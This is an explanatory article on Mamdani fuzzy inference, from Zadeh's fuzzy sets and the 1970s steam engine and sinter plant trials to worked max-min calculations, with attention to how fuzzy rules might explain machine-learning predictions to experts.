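# Mamdani fuzzy inference and its use in explaining machine-learning decisions to domain experts

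## Fuzzy sets and the problem of explaining a model to an expert

Mamdani fuzzy inference is a method for computing a number from rules in ordinary words, such as "if the pressure is high, then reduce the heat". The engineer Ebrahim Mamdani introduced it in the 1970s to control a small steam engine using an operator's rules of thumb. The method is based on fuzzy sets, which things can belong to partly. Researchers now also use it to turn the numbers that a machine-learning model produces into sentences that a doctor, an engineer or a loan officer can check against what they know.

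Suppose a doctor's software gives a 60-year-old patient with a systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) of 144 a 0.65 risk of a heart attack within ten years. The doctor must decide whether to prescribe a drug with unpleasant side effects. The software may have a good record overall, but she can't tell from the score alone whether it is wrong about this patient. If she knew that the score depended mostly on blood pressure, and that the patient had run up the stairs just before the reading, she could discount the score. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) makes the same point about a Google system that predicts heart disease from scans of the back of the eye. Doctors need to know which features of the scan led to a prediction before they can judge whether to follow it.

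### Fuzzy sets and linguistic variables

An ordinary set either contains an object or excludes it. If "high blood pressure" means a reading of 140 or more, a patient at 139 is outside the set and a patient at 141 is inside, although the two hardly differ. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) defines a fuzzy set as a class of objects with a membership function, which gives each object a degree of membership from 0 to 1. Zadeh's first example was the class of numbers "much greater than 1", to which he assigned 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95 and 500 full membership. He described such a function as precise but subjective. An ordinary set is the special case in which the function takes only the values 0 and 1.

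A function for "high blood pressure" could stay at 0 up to a reading of 120, rise in a straight line to 1 at 160, and stay at 1 above that. Between 120 and 160, a reading x belongs to "high" to degree (x − 120)/40, so a reading of 130 has degree 0.25. Readings of 139 and 141 have degrees 0.475 and 0.525, so the jump between them is gone, and the patient's reading of 144 has degree 0.6.

The figures 120 and 160 do not follow from the mathematics. In the editorial *Fuzzy Models*, Bezdek (1993) pointed out that infinitely many membership functions could represent a phrase like "close to 7", and that the modeller has to pick one to suit the application. Bezdek considered this a weakness but also a strength, because a designer can adjust the curve until the system works well. This freedom suits someone building a controller better than someone writing explanations, because a doctor who reads "the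 pressure is high" will understand "high" in her own way, whatever curve the programmer drew.

Eight years after the first paper, Zadeh's *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (1973) used fuzzy sets to build whole descriptions. Its central notion is the linguistic variable, a quantity whose values are words or phrases that each name a fuzzy set. Height is a linguistic variable if its values are "tall", "not tall", "very tall" and so on. Age is another, and Zadeh drew curves for "young" and "old". The curve for "old" starts at age 50 and gives an age y above that the degree 1/(1 + (5/(y − 50))²), which is 0.5 at 55 and 0.8 at 60. Words of amount, such as "several", "many" and "few", can also have membership functions. Zadeh's "several" includes 5 and 6 fully, 4 and 7 to degree 0.8, and 3 and 8 to degree 0.5.

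Linguistic variables allow rules of the form "IF x is small THEN y is very large", in which both halves have a definite mathematical meaning. Zadeh wanted such rules because he believed that as a system grows more complex, people lose the ability to make statements about it that are both precise and significant, so they summarise instead. He had economies, cities and patients in mind, and wrote that his approach was meant for systems too complex or too poorly defined for exact analysis. A large machine-learning model differs in that its equations are known exactly, but a person still cannot comprehend them.

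### AND, OR and NOT

A rule often has more than one condition, so its author needs a way to combine degrees. Zadeh's 1965 definitions are still the usual ones. The degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees, the degree of "A or B" is the larger, and the degree of "not A" is one minus the degree of A. For the patient, whose pressure is "high" to degree 0.6 and whose age is "old" to degree 0.8:

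| Statement | Calculation | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure is high AND the patient is old | min(0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| The pressure is high OR the patient is old | max(0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| The pressure is NOT high | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 |

With degrees of 0 and 1, these operations give the same answers as ordinary logic, but degrees in between can give surprising results. For example, "the pressure is high and not high" has a degree of min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4, whereas in ordinary logic it is a contradiction. The minimum also depends only on the condition with the lower degree, so the first line of the table would still be 0.6 if the patient were 80 instead of 60.

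The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* lists two prominent alternatives to the minimum as a definition of AND, the product of the degrees and the larger of x + y − 1 and 0. For the patient these give 0.48 and 0.4 instead of 0.6. In *Why Fuzzy Techniques in Explainable AI?*, Cohen, Bokati and colleagues give one argument for the minimum, based on the fact that an expert asked twice for the same degree will give slightly different numbers. Suppose the true degrees are 1 and 1 and the expert gives 0.9 and 0.9. The minimum is then off by 0.1, but the product is 0.81, which is off by 0.19. Cohen and colleagues report that using the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR keeps the worst such error as small as possible, which suits a single system that must not fail. Where the average error over many systems matters more, the product does better as AND, with x + y − xy as OR. The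 right choice therefore depends on the task, and an explanation that contains the word "and" depends on which definition was chosen.

### Why a degree is not a probability

Degrees of membership and probabilities both run from 0 to 1, and readers often confuse them. Bezdek illustrated the difference with a story about a traveller who comes out of the desert and finds two bottles. The first is labelled as having a membership of 0.91 in the set of drinkable liquids, and the second as having a 0.91 probability of being drinkable. The first bottle holds something fairly similar to pure water, perhaps swamp water. The second has about a nine in ten chance of being fine, but otherwise it may be deadly. The traveller then looks inside and finds beer in the first and hydrochloric acid in the second. The beer's membership is still 0.91, but the probability that the second bottle is drinkable drops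 to 0.

The risk of 0.65 is the probability of an event that will or will not happen, and in ten years nobody will need the estimate because the outcome will be known. The degree of 0.6 measures how well the word "high" fits a reading that the doctor already has, and a more exact instrument would not push it towards 0 or 1.

Degrees and probabilities also combine differently. With the definitions above, the degrees of A and B determine the degree of "A and B". The probability that two events both happen also depends on how the events are related, as Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) illustrate in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* with sunshine at noon tomorrow and rain at midnight. If each has a probability of 0.5, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

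The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, describes a "voting" interpretation of membership degrees, in which the degree of a statement is the share of people who accept it. For example, 60 out of 100 doctors might call a pressure of 144 high, and 80 might call a patient aged 60 old. If some doctors are stricter than others about every word, the 60 who accept the first statement are all among the 80 who accept the second, so 60 accept both and the minimum gives the right answer. But it gives the wrong answer if strictness about pressure is unrelated to strictness about age. The interpretation is useful because it makes the meaning of "high" something a survey could measure.

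### Black-box models and explanations

Researchers call a model a black box when its structure is so complex and non-linear that people cannot readily interpret it. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the term to most models built with machine learning. One way to make decisions understandable is to use a model whose calculation a person can follow from input to output. Another is to keep the black box and add an explanation afterwards that leaves out the details of the algorithm. Silva and colleagues take this distinction from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, along with his warning that a long enough list of rules may be harder to follow than a small neural network. This applies to fuzzy rules too, since a person can read a handful of them but not several hundred. Fuzzy rules can serve as the model that makes the decision or as an explanation of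 another model's decision. When they explain another model, they can be easy to understand but describe that model incorrectly.

Explanations produced after a model has made a prediction are most often built from a list of contributions, one for each input. A contribution is a signed number that measures how far an input moved the prediction up or down from a baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method for calculating contributions. Its baseline is the prediction one would expect without knowing any of the inputs. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order, because an input's effect can depend on which inputs were revealed before it.

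Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure and age. The expected risk is 0.30 when neither is known, 0.40 when only blood pressure is known, 0.45 when only age is known, and 0.65 when both are. Blood pressure adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.15. Age adds 0.15 or 0.25, so its contribution is 0.20. The baseline and the contributions add up to the score: 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.65. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning contributions has this property and two others, one of which is that an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more.

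LIME, an earlier method, generates many altered versions of the case, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the contributions. Lundberg and Lee describe the fitting as a balance between matching the black box near the original case and keeping the formula simple.

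That formula is a small example of a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate a black box so that people can read the simple model instead. A surrogate can also be a set of fuzzy rules. *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (2026) describes a system in which a neural network makes the prediction. For each case, the system then collects similar cases and the network's predictions for them, fits a shallow decision tree whose branches are fuzzy sets, prunes the branches with little data, and rewrites the rest as IF-THEN rules with words like "low", "medium" and "high".

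Any surrogate is judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the model it explains. Fidelity differs from accuracy. A surrogate that agrees with the black box in 95 cases out of 100 has high fidelity even if both are wrong about half the patients. The two models may also reach the same outputs in different ways. For example, a surrogate may use age where the black box uses blood pressure, since age and blood pressure rise together in most patients.

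Contributions depend on choices the reader rarely sees. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no method of calculating them is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 would mean that two methods put the inputs in the same order of importance). Changing only the baseline, the group with which the patient is compared, can change the sign of a contribution. If a model adds 0.005 to the risk for every point of blood pressure, the SHAP contribution of blood pressure is 0.005 times the difference between the patient's reading and the group's average. Against a general population with an average of 125, a patient's reading of 144 contributes +0.095. Against the patients of a heart clinic with an average of 150, it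 contributes −0.03. The patient, the model and the score are the same in both cases, but blood pressure counts as raising the risk in the first and lowering it in the second. Any sentence that counts the factors on each side therefore also depends on the baseline.

### The claim and the evidence for it

Even a sound list of contributions consists of decimals, and several fuzzy logic researchers have argued that their field has the right tool for turning it into language. Cohen and colleagues argue that explainable AI needs to translate between numerical recommendations and natural language, and that fuzzy techniques have linked the two since the 1960s. Rayz, Raskin and colleagues, in *Explainability*, compare machine-learning models to the top experts of earlier times, who were usually right and sometimes badly wrong. A doctor could be asked for her arguments and could discuss them with other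 doctors, but a program that only outputs a recommendation gives no arguments to discuss, so someone has to supply an explanation in words. Bouchon-Meunier, Laurent and Lesot, in *XAI*, add that fuzzy logic is closer to human thinking than many other formal frameworks.

These arguments are based on what fuzzy sets were designed for, which is turning an operator's words into numbers, and they barely cover the reverse step that an explanation needs. An engineer can test the numbers by running the machine, and a poorly chosen curve for "high" shows up in its behaviour. When a program turns numbers into words, no comparable test reveals that the reader took "high" to mean something else. Mencar and Alonso (2019), who work in the field, make a related concession in *Paving the way to explainable Artificial Intelligence with fuzzy modeling*, warning that fuzzy models are not automatically easy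 to understand and need careful design. The words may also please readers more than they inform them. Silva and colleagues cite findings that people prefer explanations with few causes, and favour simple explanations over more probable ones.

The claim to examine is therefore that rules and quantities in words, with the evidence for and against a decision set out separately, help an expert to judge that decision. Judging it well means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Mathematical analysis of the method and trials on industrial plant can show whether rules in words can express an expert's knowledge and what their output guarantees. Experiments on language can show whether people understand "many" and "few" as the membership functions assume, and computational tests can measure an explanation's fidelity to its model. Only studies with users, preferably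 domain experts working on real decisions, can show whether the explanations improve judgement.

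## The steam engine and the first plant trials

The first test of fuzzy rules on a real machine came out of research in the early 1970s into whether a computer could learn to control industrial equipment. The researcher was Assilian, a doctoral student working with Mamdani at Queen Mary College in London. Others had tried learning controllers mostly in simulation, so the college workshop built a model steam engine, and Assilian connected it to a small computer with 8K of memory. In his 1974 thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, he described how he tried to teach the computer, first by example and then in words.

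### Teaching by example

The engine had two controls, the heat supplied to the boiler and the opening of the throttle. The task was to bring the steam pressure and the engine's speed to their targets and hold them there. Pressure and speed affect each other, because a higher pressure drives the engine faster and a faster engine uses more steam. Assilian measured the engine's responses, fitted a rough mathematical model to them and designed a conventional digital controller from the model. This controller worked well, and he used it as a standard for judging the others.

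Assilian then built two learning controllers. One estimated from past examples which action was most probable in each state of the engine, and the other used adjustable weights, like a simple neural network. Both learned by imitating a teacher, and Assilian acted as the teacher himself. Every ten seconds a teletype printed how far the pressure and speed were from their targets, and he chose a change in the heat or the throttle. At first the printout also showed how fast each was changing, but he could not take in four numbers that quickly, so he judged the rates from a voltmeter.

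After many days of training, the controllers had still not converged on a usable policy. Assilian mostly blamed his own inconsistency. Three runs that began from the same state on different days went quite differently. In one, he raised the heat by three steps, then decided at the next reading that this was probably too much and lowered it by one. He was never sure how long the engine would take to respond, and he grew tired and frustrated over runs lasting hours.

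The commentary he kept during that run is full of sensible reasoning, for example that the pressure was rising fast and would overshoot, so the heat should come down. He understood how the engine worked but could not turn that knowledge into consistent numbers. He concluded that the real obstacle was the lack of a way to instruct the machine in words. Zadeh's fuzzy sets seemed to offer one.

Gaines and Shaw give a slightly different account in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* (1985). They write that a controller starting from nothing failed to learn before the engine ran out of water, so Mamdani and Assilian gave it a rough strategy in words to improve on. The rules worked so well that further learning only made the control worse. Mamdani and Assilian likewise wrote in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999) that they had set out to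 study how people could interact with a learning controller, and that the strategy in words proved "far better than expected" in its own right.

### Rules for the engine

The fuzzy controller had four inputs: the pressure error (how far the pressure was from its target), the speed error, and the change in each since the last reading ten seconds earlier. Its outputs were a change in the heat of up to seven steps either way and a change in the throttle of up to two. Assilian described all six quantities as big, medium or small, in the positive or negative direction, or as about zero. Errors had separate words for "just above" and "just below" the target, and a ninth word, "any", let a rule ignore an input.

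He chose the membership degrees himself. P. J. King and Mamdani printed them again in a paper for a workshop at the college in January 1976, whose proceedings Mamdani and Gaines (1976) edited as *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*. For an error above the target, measured in steps from +0 (only just above) to +6, the three words of size had these degrees:

| Word | +0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 |
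|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Big | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

An error of +4 is fully "medium", but also "big" to degree 0.4 and "small" to degree 0.1, so rules for each of the three words can apply at once.

Assilian wrote eleven rules for the heat and eleven for the throttle. He divided the engine's possible states into regions and wrote down what he would have done at the controls in each. One heat rule amounts to "if the pressure is far below its target and is not approaching it quickly, increase the heat a lot". The eleven heat rules covered most of the 182 combinations of pressure error and change in pressure error, because the words in them overlap in meaning. Where no rule applied, the computer left the heat unchanged. Where several did, it merged their outputs into one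 fuzzy set and chose the change with the highest degree of membership, or the midpoint if there was a tie. Most later controllers use the centre of gravity of the merged set instead.

On the first attempt, the pressure climbed smoothly to its target but then wandered around it. Assilian had written a monitoring program that stored the merged fuzzy set for every action and the rules that had contributed to it. He used this record to trace the problem to three rules. One of them called for no change in the heat whenever the pressure was close to its target and moving slowly in either direction, so a slow drift away went uncorrected. He narrowed that rule, made the other two call for medium changes instead of small ones, and added four more. He also deleted two throttle rules that sometimes left the speed stuck just off its target. The second attempt, with fifteen heat rules and nine throttle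 rules, was good enough that he stopped revising them.

He changed the rules and left the meanings of the words alone. Each word appeared in several rules, so a new curve for "big" would have altered every rule that used it, and he would have had to check each one. He also thought the exact curve for any single word made little difference overall.

A third version had seventeen heat rules and thirteen throttle rules, and both controls depended on both the pressure and the speed. Assilian wanted the engine to start as a steam train does, using little steam until the pressure has built up. The speed did stay low until the pressure had risen, as he intended. The pressure rose no faster than before, because the heater was already at full power, and it fell when the throttle opened, because no rule added heat at that moment. Control was no better overall, but the run is good evidence that changing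 the policy in words produced the corresponding change in the engine's behaviour.

Assilian also went back to his learning controllers and trained them to imitate the fuzzy controller, because it always chose the same action in the same state. The throttle policy was easy to learn, and one learner reproduced it exactly. For the heat, both learners disagreed with the fuzzy controller in about 16% of states. These included states in which the pressure was just below its target and rising fast, where the fuzzy rules cut the heat to prevent an overshoot and the learners increased it. In an earlier run, a learner had matched only half of the conventional controller's heat changes, but most of its answers were close. Assilian concluded that the percentage of correct matches is a poor measure of control. Measuring a surrogate model's fidelity as a percentage of agreement has the same problem, since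 it does not show how serious the disagreements are.

### How the fuzzy controller compared with a conventional one

Assilian plotted the fuzzy controller's best pressure response against the conventional controller's best and found it difficult to choose between them. He thought the same of the speed responses. Mamdani's *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (1974) presented the controller to electrical engineers as a program that interprets fuzzy conditional statements while the plant is running.

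In 1976, King and Mamdani made a stronger claim for the same 24 rules. They wrote that the conventional controller was hard to adjust because settings that suited one operating condition did not suit another, while the fuzzy controller worked well in all of them and was often better. They attributed this largely to the rules being non-linear, which allowed a strong response far from the target and a gentle one close to it. If they were right, the advantage came from how the controller's actions varied with the errors, and a table of numbers relating them in the same way would have worked equally well. Writing the rules in words let Assilian produce such a table quickly, in two attempts and without a mathematical model, although his earlier measurements had made him thoroughly familiar with the engine.

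The evidence is also limited to typical runs on one laboratory engine. The same person operated the engine, wrote the rules from their own knowledge of operating it, and judged the result.

### The sinter plant

The British Steel Corporation and the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology ran the method's first test in heavy industry at a sinter plant on Teesside in September and October 1975. A sinter plant bakes fine iron ore into lumps for the blast furnace. A drum mixes the ore with coke, other materials and water. A moving grate then carries the mixture while air passes through it and the coke burns. The mixture restricts the flow of air if it is too dry and turns to sludge if it is too wet. The aim is to keep its permeability to air steady, close to the best value but slightly on the dry side.

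G. A. Carter and M. J. Hague of British Steel reported the trial in the volume that Mamdani and Gaines edited. The plant was hard to control automatically because measurement noise made up 10% to 30% of the signal and the relation between water and permeability was non-linear and changed with the materials. Its existing conventional two-term controller adjusted the water according to the current error and the sum of past errors. Carter and Hague replaced it with a minicomputer and fifteen fuzzy rules that used the same two quantities. They ran the plant under manual control for about an hour, switched to the computer, waited for the plant to settle and compared the standard deviation of a pressure reading that reflects permeability.

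| Trial | Control | Standard deviation (volts) | Change from manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Manual | 0.27 | |
| | Fuzzy | 0.16 | −40% |
| 23 September | Manual | 0.26 | |
| | Fuzzy | 0.20 | −23% |
| | Fuzzy, output scale halved | 0.16 | −38% |
| | Fuzzy, output scale doubled | 0.27 | +4% |
| October | Manual | 0.18 | |
| | Two-term | 0.12 | −33% |

These figures give no reason to prefer either controller. The fuzzy controller's 40% reduction is larger than the conventional controller's 33%, which Carter and Hague called typical. But they also gave the conventional controller's usual range as 20% to 40%, and every fuzzy result except the one with the doubled scale falls within it. The two kinds of controller ran on different days, and the plant was already much steadier under manual control on the day of the conventional trial. The conventional controller also left the smallest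 variation of all, 0.12 volts.

Manual control was also a weak standard of comparison, because operators set the water valve only once an hour or once a shift, whereas the automatic scheme measured the permeability every 30 seconds. The trial therefore shows that fuzzy rules can run a noisy plant about as well as conventional control, which is close to what Carter and Hague claimed, but it does not show that the rules captured a good operator's skill, since no operator was adjusting the water at anything close to 30-second intervals.

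The results of 23 September are the most instructive for anyone who wants to use such rules as explanations. All three fuzzy runs used the same fifteen rules. Only the scale of the output changed, so that a "small" or "medium" change in the water meant half or twice as much as before. The results ranged from 38% better than manual control to 4% worse, but a person reading the rules would have found no difference between the best version and the worst. Assilian had found that the curve for a single word hardly mattered, but here all the output words shifted together.

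### The dispute over stability

At the workshop, P. H. Hammond of the Warren Spring Laboratory, a government research centre, objected that engineers were designing fuzzy controllers by trial and error, without a suitable theory of the controllers' stability. A controller is unstable if its corrections make the error grow or keep the plant swinging around its target. Engineers can often use a mathematical model to prove that a conventional controller is stable.

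Mamdani replied that such proofs apply to a model of the plant, which never matches the plant exactly, so they never justify full confidence. He added that rules based on common sense could not make a plant run away, and that oscillation was less serious because an engineer could correct it by tuning the rules.

He was right about models, although a proof for an approximate model is still more informative to an engineer than no proof. His other two points fit poorly with papers in the same proceedings. Carter and Hague had simulated the sinter plant before the trial and pushed both controllers to the onset of instability. The fuzzy controller did run away, though more gradually than the conventional one. King and Mamdani themselves reported trouble with a heated, stirred tank, to which they had applied the steam engine's pressure rules after adjusting the values of the words. The tank took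 up to a minute to respond to a change in heating or cooling, and its temperature oscillated around the target. The oscillation disappeared in simulation when they removed the delay. Adjusting the values helped, but they concluded that the rules would also have to take account of control actions that had not yet had time to work. The rules were sensible but omitted these pending actions, which had not mattered in the steam engine.

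Gaines suggested analysing stability by mapping which rule governs each region of states and tracing the plant's path across the map. W. J. M. Kickert, who had built a fuzzy controller for a warm-water plant, answered that this was practical only in two dimensions, while instability mattered mainly in more complex systems. P. K. M'Pherson, a systems engineer, said that fuzzy control was out of the question for fast and accurate defence systems. Mamdani agreed, saying that he did not regard fuzzy logic as a general alternative to conventional control. He had in mind plants like the sinter plant or a cement kiln.

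H. D. Smith, a psychologist, was less worried about stability because he did not expect systems such as air traffic control ever to run without people. He thought fuzzy logic could aid or guide a person who kept control there. That arrangement is much closer to a doctor using a risk score than the steam engine work was.

### Kilns and trains

Kilns suited the method because people already ran them by rules of thumb. Gaines and Shaw reproduce some from a training manual for lime kiln operators. If the temperature in the burning zone is drastically low, the operator should slow the kiln and reduce the fuel. If it is only slightly low, the operator should speed up a fan and increase the fuel. People passed such rules to each other before anyone thought of giving them to a computer, so the rules clearly can convey expertise. But a trainee who mistakes a drastically low temperature for a slightly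 low one will increase the fuel instead of reducing it.

In *Application of Fuzzy Logic to Approximate Reasoning Using Linguistic Synthesis* (1977), Mamdani described the method as a way to build a controller from a skilled operator's account of the job, and reported its use on pilot plants and in practice. Lee's chronology in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (1990) lists Østergaard's control of a heat exchanger and a cement kiln in 1977, the control of a wastewater process in 1980, and, in 1983, predictive fuzzy control, which Yasunobu, Miyamoto and colleagues developed and engineers used for automatic trains. The subway in Sendai, Japan, has used fuzzy control to drive its trains since 1987, balancing comfort, energy use, running time and stopping accuracy.

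According to Lee, experience showed that fuzzy controllers gave better results than conventional ones, but engineers still had no systematic way to design them. The applications show that the success with the steam engine was not a fluke, but they are weaker evidence that fuzzy control is better in general, because engineers are more likely to publish a controller that worked than one they abandoned.

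### Reading the rules back

These trials show that an operator's words can be used to control a plant once someone has attached suitable numbers to them. None of them tested whether putting a machine's output into words makes it clearer to people.

Assilian came closest to such a test when he used his monitoring program to find the faulty rules. He believed he would have had great difficulty improving the controller without it. He was correcting a machine's decisions with the help of the rules behind them, but he had written those rules and chosen the meaning of every word in them, so he already knew what they meant.

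By 1985 Gaines and Shaw were describing the steam-engine controller as an early expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. Their other main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could reply "why?" and see the rule that required it. The doctor could also ask "why?" after MYCIN reached a conclusion and see the whole chain of reasoning. Gaines and Shaw argued that this made such programs accountable for their conclusions. It also meant that the doctor, unlike Assilian, had to judge a decision from rules that other people had written.

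## How Mamdani inference computes an answer

A doctor can judge a decision from other people's rules only if she knows how the program gets from the rules to the decision. Mamdani inference does this in five steps, all of them simple enough to do by hand. As an invented example, suppose an emergency department rates how urgently each new patient needs care, on a scale from 0 to 10, using two rules:

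- Rule 1: if the temperature is high AND the heart rate is fast, then the urgency is high.
- Rule 2: if the temperature is normal AND the heart rate is normal, then the urgency is low.

A patient arrives with a temperature of 39 °C and a heart rate of 110 beats per minute.

### From two readings to one number

The first step, fuzzification, turns the readings into degrees of membership. In this example, membership in "high" rises in a straight line from 0 at 37 °C to 1 at 39.5 °C, and membership in "fast" rises the same way from 0 at 80 beats per minute to 1 at 130. The patient's temperature of 39 °C is high to degree (39 − 37)/2.5 = 0.8, and the heart rate of 110 is fast to degree (110 − 80)/50 = 0.6. Membership in "normal" is one minus these degrees, so the temperature is normal to degree 0.2 and the heart rate to degree 0.4.

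The second step finds each rule's firing strength, the degree to which the patient satisfies the rule's IF part. Using the minimum for AND, Rule 1 fires at min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6 and Rule 2 fires at min(0.2, 0.4) = 0.2.

The third step clips the fuzzy set in each rule's THEN part at that rule's firing strength. If an urgency u is "high" to degree u/10 and "low" to degree 1 − u/10, clipping leaves min(0.6, u/10) for Rule 1 and min(0.2, 1 − u/10) for Rule 2. A rule that barely applies can therefore give only weak support to any level of urgency.

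The fourth step, aggregation, merges the clipped sets by taking the larger degree at every level of urgency:

| Urgency u | Rule 1, clipped at 0.6 | Rule 2, clipped at 0.2 | Merged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | u/10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 6 | u/10 | 0.2 | u/10 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.6 | 1 − u/10 | 0.6 |

The merged set is a curve with a low shelf on the left, a slope in the middle and a high shelf on the right. The last step, defuzzification, reduces it to one number. The standard choice is the centre of gravity, the point where the shape under the curve would balance if cut out of cardboard. It equals the integral of u times the curve, divided by the area under the curve. The three parts have areas of 0.4, 1.6 and 2.4, for a total of 4.4. Their integrals are 0.4, 6.93 and 19.2, for a total of 26.53. The urgency is therefore 26.53/4.4 = 6.03.

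A program usually approximates this by adding up values at a limited number of points. If it uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 10, it gets 6.17 for the same patient.

The main alternative to the centre of gravity is the mean of maxima, the middle of the stretch where the curve is highest. Here that stretch runs from 6 to 10, so the answer is 8. The steam engine's first controller used much the same method. Rule 2 has no effect on the mean of maxima because it does not reach the top of the curve. Leaving out weaker rules in this way makes the answer jump when a different rule becomes the strongest. If the degrees of "high" and "fast" both rise from 0.49 to 0.51, the mean of maxima jumps from 2.45 to 7.55, while the centre of gravity moves only from 4.95 to 5.05. Babuška (2010), in *Knowledge-Based Control Systems*, recommends the centre of gravity for Mamdani inference for this reason.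 The last step has to blend the rules' conclusions because the inference itself does not.

### What an expert can read, and what the number leaves out

A doctor can check the first two steps without any mathematics. She may think that 39 °C should count as "high" to a degree above 0.8, or that the heart rate should matter less. She can also see that the heart rate limits Rule 1, since its degree is the lower of the two. The merged curve is harder to read, but she can still describe it in words. The rules support any urgency from 6 upwards fairly well and any urgency below 2 weakly, and this weak support is the evidence against treating the patient as urgent.

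The score of 6.03 does not show any of this. A patient with a temperature of 39.5 °C and a heart rate of 103 gets almost the same score, 6.04, even though Rule 2 does not fire. The 6.03 comes from fairly strong evidence with some evidence against it, while the 6.04 comes from weaker evidence with nothing against it.

The score also doesn't show how well the rules fit the patient. For a patient at 39.25 °C with a heart rate of 85, both rules fire at 0.1, and the merged curve is flat at 0.1. For a patient at 38.25 °C with a heart rate of 105, both fire at 0.5, and the curve is flat at 0.5. Both patients score exactly 5. But the first has a high fever and an almost normal heart rate, a combination that neither rule describes well, while both rules half describe the second. If the program displayed the height of the curve next to the score, the doctor could tell these cases apart.

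At 40 °C with a heart rate of 80, neither rule fires and the merged set is empty, so the centre of gravity is zero divided by zero. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2018), in *Mamdani Fuzzy Systems for Modelling and Simulation*, give the usual remedies: set a default output, widen the fuzzy sets or add rules. A default would be dangerous here if the doctor could not distinguish it from a real result. At 81 beats per minute, Rule 1 fires at 0.02 and the score becomes 5.05, which looks like an ordinary medium urgency.

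The 0 to 10 scale is also misleading, because these rules can only produce scores between 3.33 and 6.67. A patient whose temperature is fully high and whose heart rate is fully fast scores 6.67, because that is the balance point of the triangle for "high" urgency. A doctor who sees a score of 6.03 will probably think it is middling, although it is close to the maximum.

Merging by the maximum also discards the number of rules that support a conclusion, which matters for explanations. Suppose the department adds two more rules for high urgency, based on breathing and blood pressure, and both also fire at 0.6. The merged curve and the score stay the same, because only the strongest rule for each conclusion has any effect. The standard method therefore cannot show that many factors support a decision, so an explanation that includes this information needs a separate count of those factors.

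### The compact formula and Zadeh's rule of inference

The middle three steps fit into one line. Let A_k(x) be the firing strength of rule k for the input x, and let B_k(y) be the degree to which an output y belongs to the rule's THEN set. The merged set is

B′(y) = max over k of min(A_k(x), B_k(y)).

The minimum does the clipping and the maximum does the merging, so engineers also call the method max-min inference.

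The formula is a special case of something more general that Zadeh proposed in 1973, before the steam engine had run on fuzzy rules. Zadeh treated a list of rules as a fuzzy relation, a table that gives every pair of an input x and an output y a degree R(x, y). A single rule contributes min(A_k(x), B_k(y)) to the table, and the whole list takes the largest contribution for each pair. Given an input A′ that may itself be a fuzzy set, Zadeh's compositional rule of inference finds the output as

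B′(y) = max over x of min(A′(x), R(x, y)).

When the input is an exact reading x₀, A′ has degree 1 at x₀ and 0 everywhere else. Every term of the maximum except the one at x₀ is then 0, so the maximum equals R(x₀, y), which is the one-line formula above. When the input is fuzzy, Babuška shows that the two maxima can be taken in either order. The result has the same form, except that the firing strength of rule k becomes the largest value of min(A′(x), A_k(x)) over all x, which is the highest point of the overlap between the input set and the rule's set.

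The rearrangement saves a lot of computation. If temperature, heart rate and urgency each have 100 possible values, the table for the triage rules would have a million entries. Mamdani's steps need only two firing strengths and give the same result.

Babuška gives the example of a gas burner whose rules set the heating power to low when the oxygen flow is low or high, and to high when the flow is "OK". The input, "approximately OK", is a fuzzy set with degrees 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.2 at flows of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The "OK" rule fires at degree 1 and the other two at 0.2. The merged output set has degrees 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1 at powers of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and its centre of gravity is 72.1.

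Fuzzy inputs can also represent noisy measurements. Most controllers treat a reading as exact, but *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* describes one that replaced it with a triangular fuzzy set, centred on the average of several readings and with a base twice their standard deviation. If the triage patient's heart rate averages 110 with a standard deviation of 10, the triangle runs from 100 to 120. It matches "fast" to degree 0.67 and "normal" to degree 0.5, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 for an exact reading of 110. Noise can therefore strengthen rules on both sides of a decision.

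In Zadeh's table, a rule is a set of pairs that go together, not a logical implication. Izquierdo and Izquierdo stress that this limits the conclusions a reader may draw from the rule.

### Minimum or product for AND

Because the minimum depends only on the weakest condition, Rule 1 fires at 0.6 for this heart rate whenever the temperature is high to degree 0.6 or more. Zadeh noted that with max-min composition, a small change in the input may not affect the output until it passes some threshold, whereas with the product the output responds at once. The product would give Rule 1 a strength of 0.48 and Rule 2 a strength of 0.08.

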